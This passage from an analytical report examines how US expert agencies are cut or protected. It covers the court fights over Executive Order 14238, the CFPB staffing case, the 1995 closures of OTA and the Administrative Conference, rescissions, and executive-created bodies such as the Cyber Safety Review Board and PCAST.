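Court records show that only the museum and library institute later withdrew from this appeal, though accounts differ on whether the administration dropped it. The timeline in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Gutting IMLS and Other Small Agencies* shows that the First Circuit granted the institute's request on April 6, 2026. The other three agencies continued, and the First Circuit (2026) lists the case among those it heard on September 16. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

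According to Law360's *1st Circ. Hints Trump Admin Sought To Skirt Review Of Cuts*, the judges repeatedly suggested at the hearing that the administration had deliberately issued no written guidance before the cuts to avoid review. Questions at a hearing are a poor guide to a ruling, but these concerned the government's central defense, that the agencies never made a closure decision that a court could review.

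### What persuaded the court

McConnell relied heavily on specific statutory duties in concluding that the cuts were illegal. The law on the homelessness council requires an executive director and "not less than 5" regional coordinators. The council's two employees could not fill those six positions, so the judge did not have to decide how many people the work requires.

McConnell also relied on money that Congress had set aside for each agency by name, from $4.3 million for the homelessness council to $294.8 million for the museum and library institute. The government had compared its cuts to those in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), in which the Supreme Court let the Indian Health Service end a program that treated children. No statute had named that program, its money came out of a lump sum, and Congress had not said how to staff or run it. McConnell found that the four agencies differed on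 all three points.

An expert office created by the executive is usually much more like the children's program. The AI center at NIST is a partial exception because it has a specified amount of money, but no law requires it to have any staff.

The evidence that work had stopped was unusually strong. The Commerce Department gave notice that it was abolishing every position in the minority business agency. The mediation service announced that it would stop working on public-sector disputes, the museum and library institute canceled more than 1,000 grants with a form letter, and the homelessness council told callers that it had shut down. A more patient administration could have kept a few people in each office and let every task slow down, which would have made the states' case much harder to prove.

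McConnell also held that the agencies had acted arbitrarily because they had not explained the cuts, analyzed which functions the law required, or considered the people who relied on them. The government did not contest any of this in its final briefs. Part of the judgment therefore rests on omissions that another administration could correct.

### The administration's case

The Justice Department's main argument is that Trump asked only for what the law permits. His order told agencies to cut "to the maximum extent consistent with applicable law", and the department saw no credible evidence that any of them had decided to close entirely. It argues that the injunction made a judge the "superintendent" of three agencies' daily work, and that deciding how many people an agency needs is ordinary management, which the Constitution leaves to the executive.

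This argument has some force, because Congress seldom specifies staff numbers and a judge has no obvious way to work out how many mediators a mediation service should employ. But it applies poorly to an agency that has nobody left, or fewer people than its statute requires.

The department also argues that the states cannot sue because they have no legal interest in supervising the government in general. It says "closure decision" is merely a label for hundreds of smaller choices, while the Administrative Procedure Act covers only discrete, final actions. It also argues that disputes over canceled grants are contract cases for the Court of Federal Claims, and that disputes over layoffs belong in the separate review system that Congress created for federal employees in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. The states cannot use that system themselves, which the U.S. Department of Justice calls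 "a feature, not a bug".

If courts accepted all of these arguments, employees could contest their layoffs and grantees could seek their money, but it is hard to see who could challenge the closure of the whole agency as illegal. In a related case about the Education Department, the First Circuit was reluctant to believe that Congress meant to let only the fired employees challenge the mass firing of a statutory agency's staff.

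The Supreme Court has been more sympathetic to the administration, at least while cases are pending. On July 8, 2025, in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees*, it let agencies carry out a government-wide order on mass layoffs. The Court thought the order was probably lawful but took no position on any particular agency's plan. Six days later, in *McMahon v. New York*, it let the Education Department lay off nearly 1,400 people, although Congress had created the department by law. The Court did not explain that decision. On July 23, in *Trump v. Boyle*, it said that such interim orders do not settle the law but should inform how lower courts handle similar cases.

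An interim order can matter more than the final judgment, because a specialist laid off in July will often have another job by the time a court finds the layoff illegal. Even if a judge orders the agency to reopen the position, the specialist does not have to return.

In August 2025, five Supreme Court justices thought that challenges to canceled health research grants belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, while a different five thought that a district court could hear a challenge to the policy behind the cancellations. Justice Amy Coney Barrett was the only member of both majorities. Judge McConnell used this distinction to keep the Rhode Island case in district court, reasoning that the states were mainly challenging a policy of dismantling agencies.

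Who may sue is a particular problem for expert bodies. The states could point to lost grants and services, but a body that tests products or writes reports for the public may have no user who loses anything so concrete. The homelessness council comes closest to such a body, since it gives no grants and mostly offers research, guidance and contacts. McConnell accepted that losing this help would harm the states, but the First Circuit did not consider the council when it refused to suspend the injunction, so the pending appeal will be the first real test of that point.

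It also matters whether anyone sues. The same executive order covered the Wilson Center, but the states left it out of their case, so the judgment does not protect it.

### How small can an agency get?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a regulator rather than an expert body, but the dispute over its staff is the fullest test so far of how far a president can shrink an agency that a statute requires. In 2025 its leaders planned to cut about 90% of its employees. The employees' union sued the acting director, Russell Vought, who also runs OMB. In March, Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the federal district court in Washington blocked mass layoffs. She found that the administration probably had no authority to eliminate, in practice, an agency that Congress had required to exist and to perform specific duties.

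The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court above Jackson, has changed course several times. A three-judge panel at first allowed some layoffs, then barred them all on April 28. On August 15 a divided panel sided with the administration. According to Mealey's *En Banc Rehearing Granted After Split D.C. Circuit Rules On CFPB Firings* (2026), the majority held that claims about lost jobs had to go through the civil service system. It also held that the union had wrongly bundled many separate actions into one shutdown plan. The union objected that the panel had made judicial review depend on an agency's public statements, and that this would let agencies avoid the courts, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

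The full court threw out the panel's decision on December 17, 2025, and blocked the firings again (Bloomberg Government, *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump’s Bid to Dismantle CFPB*, 2025). It heard the case in February 2026. In late March the administration submitted a new plan that would keep about 556 people at the CFPB.

On June 19 the full court refused to let that plan take effect immediately. It sent the case back to Jackson to decide whether the plan and other developments justified changing the injunction. It kept control of the appeal and declined to set the 45-day deadline the CFPB had asked for. The Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court* (2026) describes the order as neither a clear victory nor a clear defeat for either side.

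The staff numbers are more informative than the rulings. The CFPB once had about 1,723 employees, so the original plan would have left roughly 170. The new plan would keep more than three times as many, under the same law and the same acting director. The administration seems to have raised its estimate of the statutory minimum because it had to defend the number in court.

But by the time the CFPB submitted the new plan, its workforce had already fallen by nearly a third, to about 1,174, even though court orders had blocked mass layoffs for almost the whole period. Many of the employees who left probably did so voluntarily. An injunction can stop an agency from firing its staff, but it can't do much to keep them from resigning when the agency's leaders want it to shrink.

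The new plan is also harder to challenge in court than the cuts in the Rhode Island case. It keeps some staff for supervision, enforcement, research and other functions, and the CFPB presents it as a full reassessment of what its duties require. Jackson therefore had to consider whether 556 people can do the work that Congress assigned. No judge in the Rhode Island case has faced a question like that, because the cuts there left so little room for dispute.

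### Wording that a court can enforce

A president can cut an expert body back to what the law requires, so the body's protection depends on the law's exact words. The most basic difference is between "shall", which normally creates a duty, and "may", which gives permission. If Congress passed a law saying that a testing center "may" evaluate new products, a director who evaluated none would not be breaking it, and an order like Trump's could end the evaluations immediately.

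The word "shall" in a statute does not always let a court order an agency to act, because a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups sued to make the Bureau of Land Management keep off-road vehicles out of areas that might become protected wilderness. The law required the bureau to manage those areas without impairing their suitability for that protection. The Supreme Court agreed that this was a duty, but a judge could not order any specific step because the law left the means to the bureau.

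The justices contrasted this with a law that required the Federal Communications Commission to issue certain regulations within six months. They wrote that a court could enforce that deadline but could not dictate the regulations' content. For an expert body, the equivalent is a report due on a fixed date. A judge has much less to enforce when a law states only a general purpose. For example, the museum and library institute's law makes it responsible for ensuring that services are "adequate" to meet the public's essential needs, and an official could defend almost any level of service as adequate.

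A statute protects an expert body more when it names an office than when it names only a function, as the meat inspection law showed, though a named office may still end up very small. Requiring a specific number of staff protects it even more, as the homelessness council's five coordinators show.

Congress has good reasons not to write every law this way. An expert body's work changes, and a fixed number of positions or a list of required reports can soon be out of date. Listing specific duties is also risky, because under an order like 14238 a hostile administration can treat everything else the body does as non-statutory and eliminate it.

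The National Climate Assessment shows that a statute can impose a clear duty without protecting the people who carry it out. Under the Global Change Research Act of 1990, the government "shall" produce this report on climate change and its effects at least every four years. The Act lists what the report must analyze, but it does not require a standing staff or specify how to choose the authors.

On April 28, 2025, the administration dismissed the nearly 400 experts, most of them volunteers, who were working on the sixth edition, saying it was reevaluating the report's scope in accordance with the 1990 act. The previous edition had come out in November 2023, so the next was not due until late 2027. The dismissals did not violate that deadline, and any lawsuit over a missing report would probably have to wait until it passed.

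Such a lawsuit has worked before. The George W. Bush administration missed a November 2004 deadline for the assessment, and environmental groups sued. In August 2007 a federal judge in California ordered the government to produce the report, which it did in May 2008, three and a half years late. But a court could not have required the same authors or depth. An administration that wanted to weaken the next edition could publish a much shorter one, written by people it chose, and argue that it had met every requirement.

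### Removing the people in charge

Some statutes also try to protect the officials who run a body from being fired. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which a president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress gave many other boards and commissions similar protection. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court sided with President Trump, who had fired a commissioner without any such cause.

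The fixed term has weakened most as an insulating feature. It still sets the date when an appointment ends, but it no longer gives the head of an independent agency much assurance of serving until then. Party balance is weaker too, because a president can remove the other party's members and leave their seats empty, as Trump did with the trade commission's two Democrats in March 2025. Lewis's estimates for these two features date from a time when the 1935 ruling still protected many commissioners, so they probably overstate the features' current value.

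The ruling concerned removal, so it does not give a president the power to abolish a body, drop one of its duties or cancel its appropriation. Removal is also a separate issue from whether an agency may send its budget request straight to Congress. The heads of most expert offices inside departments had no removal protection to lose. The AI center's director, for instance, reports to the director of NIST, who already served at the president's pleasure.

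For independent bodies, though, the ruling makes it easier to cut staff to the statutory minimum, because the head of the agency usually estimates what that minimum is. A president can now more easily replace a head who reports that the law requires 13 people with one who reports that it requires two. The ruling probably also weakens the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members had relied on the same kind of protection from removal. The board hears many federal employees' appeals, and the administration argues that laid-off workers should take their claims there instead of to a district court.

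## How a body can lose its money while its statute stands

A law that creates an expert body lasts until Congress repeals it, but Congress usually funds the body one year at a time. Opponents who cannot repeal the law can try to block the funding instead. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and the Administrative Conference of the United States both closed this way in 1995, while the laws that created them stayed in force.

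### Why the annual money is the weak point

An annual appropriation expires on September 30, so a body's supporters have to get it into a spending bill every year. If opponents keep it out even once, the body loses that funding.

Different committees handle repeal and funding. A repeal normally starts in the committee that wrote the body's statute, whose members often know the body's work. Appropriations committees write the spending bills, and a small body's budget may depend on one subcommittee chair or on the few members who reconcile the House and Senate versions. House rules generally forbid appropriators to change existing law in a spending bill, but appropriators can still leave out a body's funding because doing so doesn't change its statute.

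A spending bill covers many agencies, so few members will vote against it, and few presidents will veto it, to save one small office. When Congress is late with these bills, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds most agencies at close to the previous year's level. This protects a body while Congress negotiates, but not if the final bill omits its funding.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

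Congress created OTA in October 1972, largely because members disliked relying on the executive branch for technical advice. During the House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* gives the fullest account of what followed.

The act put OTA under a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, plus the office's director, who had no vote. The chair alternated between the two houses. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could remove the director early. Committee chairs and the board could request studies, and the director could start one after consulting the board.

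OTA's first appropriation, for fiscal 1974, was $2 million. By fiscal 1995 it had $21.3 million, although its inflation-adjusted budget had peaked in 1992. Appropriators also capped its staff at 143 from fiscal 1985. OTA relied heavily on contractors, which probably explains why it reported a staffing level of 210 in fiscal 1993. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

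In 1995 a new Republican majority set out to shrink the government and included Congress's own agencies in the cuts. The House never formally appointed its members to OTA's board that year, so only the senators served. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds the legislative branch, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies and outside bodies could do the same work.

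Many members also complained that the office's reports, which often took 18 months or more, arrived after Congress had made its decisions. Some conservatives had accused it of bias since the 1980s, when it published work critical of President Reagan's missile defense plan. As early as 1979, the chairman of the Senate subcommittee that funded OTA said he doubted the need for it.

The House committee's bill gave OTA no money. Representative Amo Houghton proposed a compromise that would have moved most of its analysts and money into the Congressional Research Service, cutting 50 of 190 jobs and reducing the budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote at the time that the House had adopted a transfer of OTA's functions, but according to the Congressional Research Service history, Houghton's amendment did not pass. The Senate committee's account is probably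 more reliable because the committee was responding to the House bill. It opposed the transfer because it thought a merger would damage the research service, and the final law did not include it.

President Clinton vetoed the bill because he objected to Congress funding itself before it had finished the rest of the budget, not because he wanted to save OTA. He called it "a disciplined bill." Congress later passed the same provisions in a second bill, which became law and gave OTA $3.6 million for an orderly closure. Funding ended by February 1996.

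OTA did not have to send its budget through the White House, a feature that Lewis associated with longer life, but this did not help when Congress cut its funding. The 1972 act is still in the US Code, with its provisions for a board, a director and a list of duties, but no office exists to carry out those duties.

### Twenty-five years of attempts to refund it

Because the act survives, Congress could probably bring OTA back with an appropriation alone. The 1995 spending law did refer to the office's "abolition", so the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might also want to state that the old act applies. Congressional leaders would then have to appoint a board, the board would choose a director, and the director would have to hire an entirely new staff.

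The first attempts were bills to authorize money. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, introduced one in 2001 with 87 cosponsors and another in 2003 with 65, each authorizing $20 million a year. Neither got out of committee, and even if one had passed, OTA would still have needed an appropriation.

Supporters then tried to amend the spending bills. Holt in 2011 and 2014, and Representative Mark Takano from 2016 to 2018, asked for small sums, usually $2.5 million. The House rejected all five amendments, including Takano's first by 179 votes to 223. Each would have taken the money from another account, such as the fund for restoring the House's historic buildings, so reviving the office, which many members had never used, meant cutting something they already had.

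The closest attempt came in 2019, when the House, by then under Democratic control, approved $6 million to restart OTA. The final spending law for fiscal 2020 left the money out. Many members believed that GAO, which had started doing technology assessments in 2002, was already filling the gap. A National Academy of Public Administration panel that studied Congress's need for technical advice that year did not evaluate reviving OTA. One of its members explained that Congress had chosen not to revive the office for 25 years, which raised doubts about whether support for it would last.

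### The Administrative Conference

Congress created the Administrative Conference in 1964 but provided no appropriation until 1968, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Administrative Conference of the United States* (2010). It then worked for 27 years with a small staff, academic consultants and volunteer lawyers, and issued about 200 recommendations on how agencies should make rules and decide cases. Agencies or Congress adopted most of them at least in part.

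In *An Informal Legislative History of the Reauthorization of the Administrative Conference* (2015), Susan Jensen, a House Judiciary Committee lawyer who worked on the conference's revival, describes how it closed and reopened. In 1995 the House voted to provide only enough money to shut it down. The Senate restored $1.8 million by voice vote. Members of both parties wrote to support the Senate's figure, including the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee responsible for the conference's statute. Justices Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer, who had taken part in its work, wrote letters praising the conference.

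The negotiators for the two houses nevertheless agreed on $600,000, which the conference could use only for its own "prompt and orderly termination". It stopped work on October 31, 1995. Jensen finds no definitive reason for the decision. Few members of Congress knew what the conference did, some thought its work redundant, and a proposal to review the performance of administrative law judges had made it enemies.

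Congress remained interested in the conference's work. Nine months before the closure, it passed a law ordering the conference to study employment protections at GAO and two other agencies. Other statutes still required agencies to consult the conference before issuing certain rules. For more than ten years after the conference closed, members kept introducing bills to give it new duties.

Its revival began in 2003, when Representative Chris Cannon, a Utah Republican, took over the House subcommittee and made that a priority. Scalia and Breyer testified together in May 2004. Cannon introduced a bill that July, both houses passed it in October without a recorded vote, and President George W. Bush signed it on October 30. The law added four purposes to the 1964 act and authorized $3 million to $3.2 million a year through fiscal 2007.

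Congress appropriated none of this money before the authorization expired. In July 2008 Bush signed another authorization, for $3.2 million a year through fiscal 2011. Congress made its first appropriation, $1.5 million, in March 2009.

Even then the conference could not open immediately, because its statute requires a chair whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. President Obama did not nominate one until November 2009. In the meantime, a House committee refused to raise the conference's funding to the $2.6 million he had requested, noting that the conference had no chair or staff and had spent nothing. Congress had to let the conference keep half of its first appropriation past the end of the fiscal year. The chair took office in April 2010, and the members held their first full meeting that December.

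### What the surviving statutes were worth

The table compares the two cases, using dates and sums from Jensen and the Congressional Research Service.

| | OTA | Administrative Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Creating act | 1972 | 1964 |
| First appropriation | Fiscal 1974 | 1968 |
| Money to close | $3.6 million | $600,000 |
| New authorization after closure | None | 2004 and 2008 |
| First new appropriation | None; the House approved $6 million in 2019 | $1.5 million, March 2009 |
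| Reopened | No | April 2010 |

The old act made the conference easier to revive because supporters did not have to reopen arguments about its duties, membership or independence. Cannon's bill became law about three months after he introduced it, which would have been quick for a new agency.

Getting the money took more than four years longer. The conference did not legally need the new authorizations, since Congress can fund an agency whose authorization has lapsed. Jensen explains that they were mainly a way for one committee to signal its approval to another. The conference has since received money without a current authorization. The US Code's *Authorization of appropriations* (2020) still listed no sums after fiscal 2011, yet Congress gave the conference $3.1 million for fiscal 2019.

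OTA's act survived too, so the statute cannot explain why only the conference came back. The conference was much cheaper than OTA and had a persistent sponsor in the majority party, supporters in both parties and a reputation for neutrality. OTA's early revival bills had more cosponsors, but many Republicans remembered OTA as biased, and GAO was already doing some of OTA's work.

A surviving statute also does not preserve the organization. The conference's former research director recalled that officials gave away its resources and archives in a hurry and laid off the staff. More than 14 years later, the new chair had to recruit again. An expert body's main asset is people who know the subject, so reviving one after that long is close to starting over.

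### What a president can do about the money

A president who wants to close a statutory body can ask Congress not to fund it. The request has no legal force, and Congress often ignores it. For fiscal 2026, President Trump proposed eliminating 46 agencies and programs, and Congress rejected 44 of the proposals, according to a count in Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure*.

Most of the 44 received about as much as before. AmeriCorps, for which Trump had requested nothing, got $1.25 billion, and the parent agency of Voice of America got $653 million. Congress also rejected proposals to eliminate two small expert bodies, the homelessness council and the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which investigates industrial accidents. Republicans held the presidency and both houses at the time, so one-party control was not enough to make appropriators willing to close agencies.

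One of the two exceptions was a relocation office that had nearly finished its work. The other was the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which had already lost its money through a rescission, a law that cancels an appropriation. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president can propose a rescission in a special message to Congress and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal. If Congress does not pass a bill in that time, the president must release the money.

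The Impoundment Control Act limits Senate debate on a rescission bill, so a minority cannot filibuster it. An agency's opponents can therefore cancel its money with a simple majority, even if appropriating it took votes from both parties. This rarely happens. The Rescissions Act of July 2025, which took $1.1 billion from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, was a president's first success with such a bill since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

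An administration can also withhold money without sending any message. In June 2025 GAO concluded that the Institute of Museum and Library Services had broken the 1974 act this way. The institute had not answered GAO's questions, so GAO relied on court testimony and public spending data. Such a finding records the violation but does not release the money. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, called GAO's findings "non-events with no consequence", according to WBHM's *The White House rejects a watchdog finding that it’s breaking the law*.

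Courts can do more, but they too have been cautious about ordering payment. In March 2026 the First Circuit upheld an injunction against the administration's 2025 freeze on grants and loans, but struck out a part requiring agencies to "release and transmit" paused funds (Dowling, 2026, *Halt on White House Spending Freeze Upheld by First Circuit*).

### Running out the clock

A president can also use the 45-day period to carry out a pocket rescission. The president proposes a rescission less than 45 days before an appropriation expires and withholds the money throughout, so it can lapse before Congress acts. Supporters argue that the 1974 act sets no deadline for sending a special message. GAO responds that the act lets a president delay spending but not cancel it without a vote, and that a late message turns the power to delay into a power to cancel.

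Trump used the tactic in August 2025 to withhold $4.9 billion in foreign aid, the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years. A district judge ruled it illegal on September 3, and an appeals court left that ruling in place. On September 26, four days before the money expired, the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding it. The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (2026) notes that the Court thought the plaintiffs probably could not sue and never decided whether the tactic was legal. The Court also considered the president's authority over foreign affairs, so it could rule differently on domestic spending.

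On September 25, 2026, Trump proposed canceling about $810 million from 11 accounts, including money for immigrant services, health and education. The fiscal year had five days left, and the House was not due back until after the November election. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the move illegal, according to Roll Call's *White House cancels health, education funds approved by Congress* (2026).

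GAO issued its decision on the message, B-338788, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), on September 29. It found that the president could not withhold the money past its expiration date, "regardless of size", as Freking (2026) reported in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. But the fiscal year ended the next day, and GAO could not make the administration spend the money. Senate Majority Leader John Thune expected the courts to settle the matter.

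The phrase "regardless of size" matters for small offices because a pocket rescission of a few million dollars could cancel a year of an expert body's work and would attract much less attention than one of $4.9 billion. The tactic works only on money that is about to expire, so Congress can reduce the risk by making an appropriation available for several years or until the agency spends it.

Funding a body outside annual appropriations avoids some of these problems but creates another. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so appropriators cannot close it by leaving it out of a bill. But its director has to request the money, and in 2025 Vought, who was running the bureau, stopped asking. He requested $145 million in January 2026, after a judge ordered him to.

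### A line in the budget or a share of the parent's

An office funded from its parent's lump sum can lose money even when Congress recommends an amount for it. Suppose Congress gives a research institute $1 billion, and the committee report accompanying the bill recommends $10 million for a testing center. Because a committee report is not law, the institute's director could spend $4 million on testing and the other $6 million on something else within the appropriation's purpose. The institute would still have spent its full $1 billion, so this would not be an impoundment, and the president would not need to send Congress a message.

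Agencies usually follow committee reports even when they don't have to, because the committees that write them also set the agencies' funding for the next year. A center's supporters can complain to those committees, but they would have little chance in court, as the Indian Health Service case showed.

If the law itself required the institute to spend "not less than" $10 million on the center, the director could not move the money elsewhere. Withholding it would also be easier for GAO to detect and for a court to judge. The AI center's "up to" wording sets no minimum.

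A separate appropriation is also easier to target, whether through a president's rescission message or an amendment in Congress. Both bodies that closed in 1995 had their own appropriations, each small enough to remove without affecting the rest of the bill.

GAO's technology assessment work shows the advantage of being less visible. It began as a pilot project after House and Senate negotiators on a spending bill directed GAO, in their 2001 report, to spend up to $500,000 of its own appropriation on it. GAO published the first assessment in November 2002. As of 2020, Congress had never given GAO specific statutory authority for this work and had guided it almost entirely through committee reports. In some years appropriators gave no direction, but GAO could continue the work using its general budget. By April 2020 it had published 16 assessments and planned to expand its science and technology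 team from 49 people to as many as 140. OTA had no funding over the same period, although its statute remained intact.

This arrangement worked because GAO's leaders wanted to do the work. A small office is therefore better off with its own budget line when its parent agency is hostile and it has support in Congress. It may be safer inside the parent's lump-sum appropriation if the parent supports it but members of the appropriations committees oppose it.

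## What happens to bodies the executive creates, including those later codified

GAO's technology assessments continued because GAO's leaders wanted them. Bodies that a president or department head creates also depend on support from those in charge, and they can lose it the day a new administration takes office. Yet some have outlasted many presidents without an establishing statute. Others gained a statute decades after they began, and in 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismantle two of these later-codified bodies.

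### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate serious computer security incidents and recommend how to prevent more, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. The department's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023) allowed up to 20 members from government and industry, who received no pay for serving. Congress had funded the board at $3.2 million, enough for a staff of seven. The charter lasted two years, and the secretary could renew it or end the board early.

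The board finished three reviews. In the last, published in April 2024, it concluded that hackers affiliated with China got into senior officials' email because of a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft. It then began reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into telephone networks and targeted prominent politicians, including people close to Donald Trump.

On January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman stopped this work with a memo ending all current memberships on the department's advisory committees. According to Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against 'misuse of resources'* (2025), Huffman cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and told the outgoing members they were welcome to reapply. The memo did not revoke Biden's order or cancel the charter, so the board still existed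 on paper but had no members.

A dismissed member said in Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) that the Salt Typhoon review was in its early stages and that the board had needed a few years to work out how to run an investigation. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected any successors to start almost from scratch, even with notes from the interviews. Four Democratic senators wrote in a May 2025 letter that the review had been "effectively terminated" (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025).

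Some Republicans thought the dismissals were reasonable. Representative Mark Green, then chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the department's new leaders should be able to decide the board's future. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who now chairs the committee, asked for a review of the board's structure before the department rebuilt it, because he saw no safeguard against conflicts of interest. His concern was fair, since a member from a private company could judge a competitor, although the charter did require members to disclose such conflicts.

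It is harder to explain why the seats stayed empty. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, found that the department had still not announced new members in November 2026, 22 months after the memo. Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency had just suffered major outages within six days. Officials had not tied any of the outages to hackers, and the board had never reviewed an accidental one, so it might not have reviewed these.

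### Would a statute have saved it?

The Department of Homeland Security had asked Congress for a statute in 2023. Its draft, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have required the secretary to establish the board. The department wanted the law mainly to authorize funding and give the board subpoena power, according to The Record's *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board*. Congress did not pass the bill.

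Because Huffman's memo applied to the whole department, it is a useful test of what such a law would have done. Senator Gary Peters protested in a letter that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) published with a list of 35 of the department's committees. According to the list, Congress had created 20 of them, and those 20 lost their members on the same day as the cyber board.

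The statutes made a difference only later. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*, the department announced in March 2025 that it would terminate several discretionary committees, including an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board separate from the institute at NIST. The department could not terminate a committee that Congress had required. In WorkBoat's *Trump administration dismisses members of all federal maritime advisory committees*, a towing industry representative noted that the legal framework for the Coast Guard's committees remained, so the department could look for new members at any time.

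The fishing safety committee's statute did not get its seats filled quickly. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Re-solicitation for applications for the National Commercial Fishing Safety Advisory Committee* (2025), the second call for applicants, is dated December 8, more than ten months after the memo, and all 18 seats were open. Similarly, a statute for the cyber board would probably have kept its seats available for a later secretary to fill without saving the Salt Typhoon review.

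Members of Congress have since proposed two replacements. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for an independent board with subpoena power. In November Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced one for a board inside the department's cybersecurity agency. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027.

### A council that each president recreates

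The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) has had no more legal protection than the cyber board, but it has lasted, with gaps, since George H. W. Bush created it by executive order in 1990. Every president since then has issued his own order for it, and Trump has issued two, in 2019 and 2025.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is useful to presidents and costs them very little. Its members are outside scientists and executives who serve part-time, and the Energy Department provides its support. Each president chooses the members, can ask them about whatever the White House is working on, and can ignore their advice. In 2016 the council criticized several kinds of forensic evidence, such as bite-mark comparison, and the Justice Department declined to adopt its recommendations.

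A president who does not want a council's advice can also choose not to set one up. Trump took almost three years to create one in his first term and three days in his second.

A president may abolish an advisory body when its advice is unwelcome, as an earlier council shows. President Eisenhower brought a Science Advisory Committee into the White House in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. President Nixon abolished it in 1973, after some of its members had publicly opposed his plans for a supersonic airliner and a missile defense system.

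Congress tried to make scientific advice more permanent with a 1976 law that created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a President's Committee on Science and Technology. The office still exists, but President Carter abolished the committee through a reorganization plan he sent to Congress in 1977. Even a president without the power to reorganize could ignore a committee he didn't want.

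Mainly the council's name and role have lasted since 1990. A new president usually brings in new members, and no rule obliges them to finish their predecessors' studies. A researcher could reasonably count PCAST as one council that has lasted 36 years or as seven shorter ones, one for each order. Bodies based on a president's order were the most fragile group in Carpenter and Lewis's data, and PCAST looks like an exception only if it is counted as a single body.

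### How the EPA outgrew its origins

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a regulator with a large scientific staff, also began without an act of Congress establishing it. Nixon's reorganization plan, which took effect in December 1970, combined pollution programs from several departments, so the agency started with more than 5,000 employees, working laboratories and duties under existing law.

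Congress soon gave the EPA many more duties. On December 31, 1970, less than a month after the agency opened, Nixon signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that required its administrator to set national air quality standards. Over the next six years, Congress passed major laws on water pollution, drinking water, toxic chemicals and hazardous waste, each giving the administrator new duties. A president who closed the agency would still have had to find someone to do this work.

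Many people outside the agency also have a stake in it. States run many of its programs with federal grants. Companies need its approval to sell new pesticides, chemicals and cars, so even businesses that dislike its rules need someone there to process their applications. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue the administrator for failing to perform a mandatory duty, so opponents of a closure would have little trouble finding a plaintiff.

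Trump asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half for fiscal 2026. Congress rejected most of the cut, and the agency still has its own title in Congress's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026).

The EPA is therefore a weak counterexample to the rule that bodies need a statute to last. Statutes have given it duties from the beginning, although it has no establishing act of the usual kind, and in 1984 Congress ratified the Nixon plan that created it. Its history suggests that the duties Congress assigns to a body can matter more than how the body began.

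Few expert bodies can protect themselves this way, because nobody needs their permission to act. In July 2025, for example, the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which had supplied much of the science behind its regulations, and create a new science office under the administrator. The EPA's legal duties made the agency very hard to abolish, but they did not prevent the administrator from breaking up its main research arm.

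### The Minority Business Development Agency

The closest test of codification is the Minority Business Development Agency, which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. It funds centers that advise minority-owned businesses and help them find capital and contracts. President Nixon created it by executive order in 1969 as the Office of Minority Business Enterprise, and it took its present name in 1979.

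For 52 years the agency had no establishing statute, but Congress funded it every year. In 2017, Trump proposed in his budget to eliminate it, but Congress kept funding it and the agency survived.

Congress codified the Minority Business Development Agency in 2021 as an agency within the Department of Commerce. The law put a Senate-confirmed under secretary in charge and required the agency to run certain programs, including its business centers. By early 2025 it supported 41 of these centers, according to a court brief by the National Federation of Federal Employees (2025), the union that represents its staff.

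The statute was just over three years old when Trump signed Executive Order 14238 on March 14, 2025. A week later, the agency put employees on leave and told them layoffs would follow within 30 days. The few who remained had to drop many of their projects and help wind the agency down. The table shows how many staff the agency had available over time.

| Date | Staff available | What happened |
|---|---|---|
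| Early March 2025 | 49 | The last weeks before the order |
| March 21, 2025 | 3 | The other 46 go on paid leave |
| Later that spring | 0 | The last three move to other offices |
| May 20, 2025 | 35 | Staff return after Judge McConnell's injunction |
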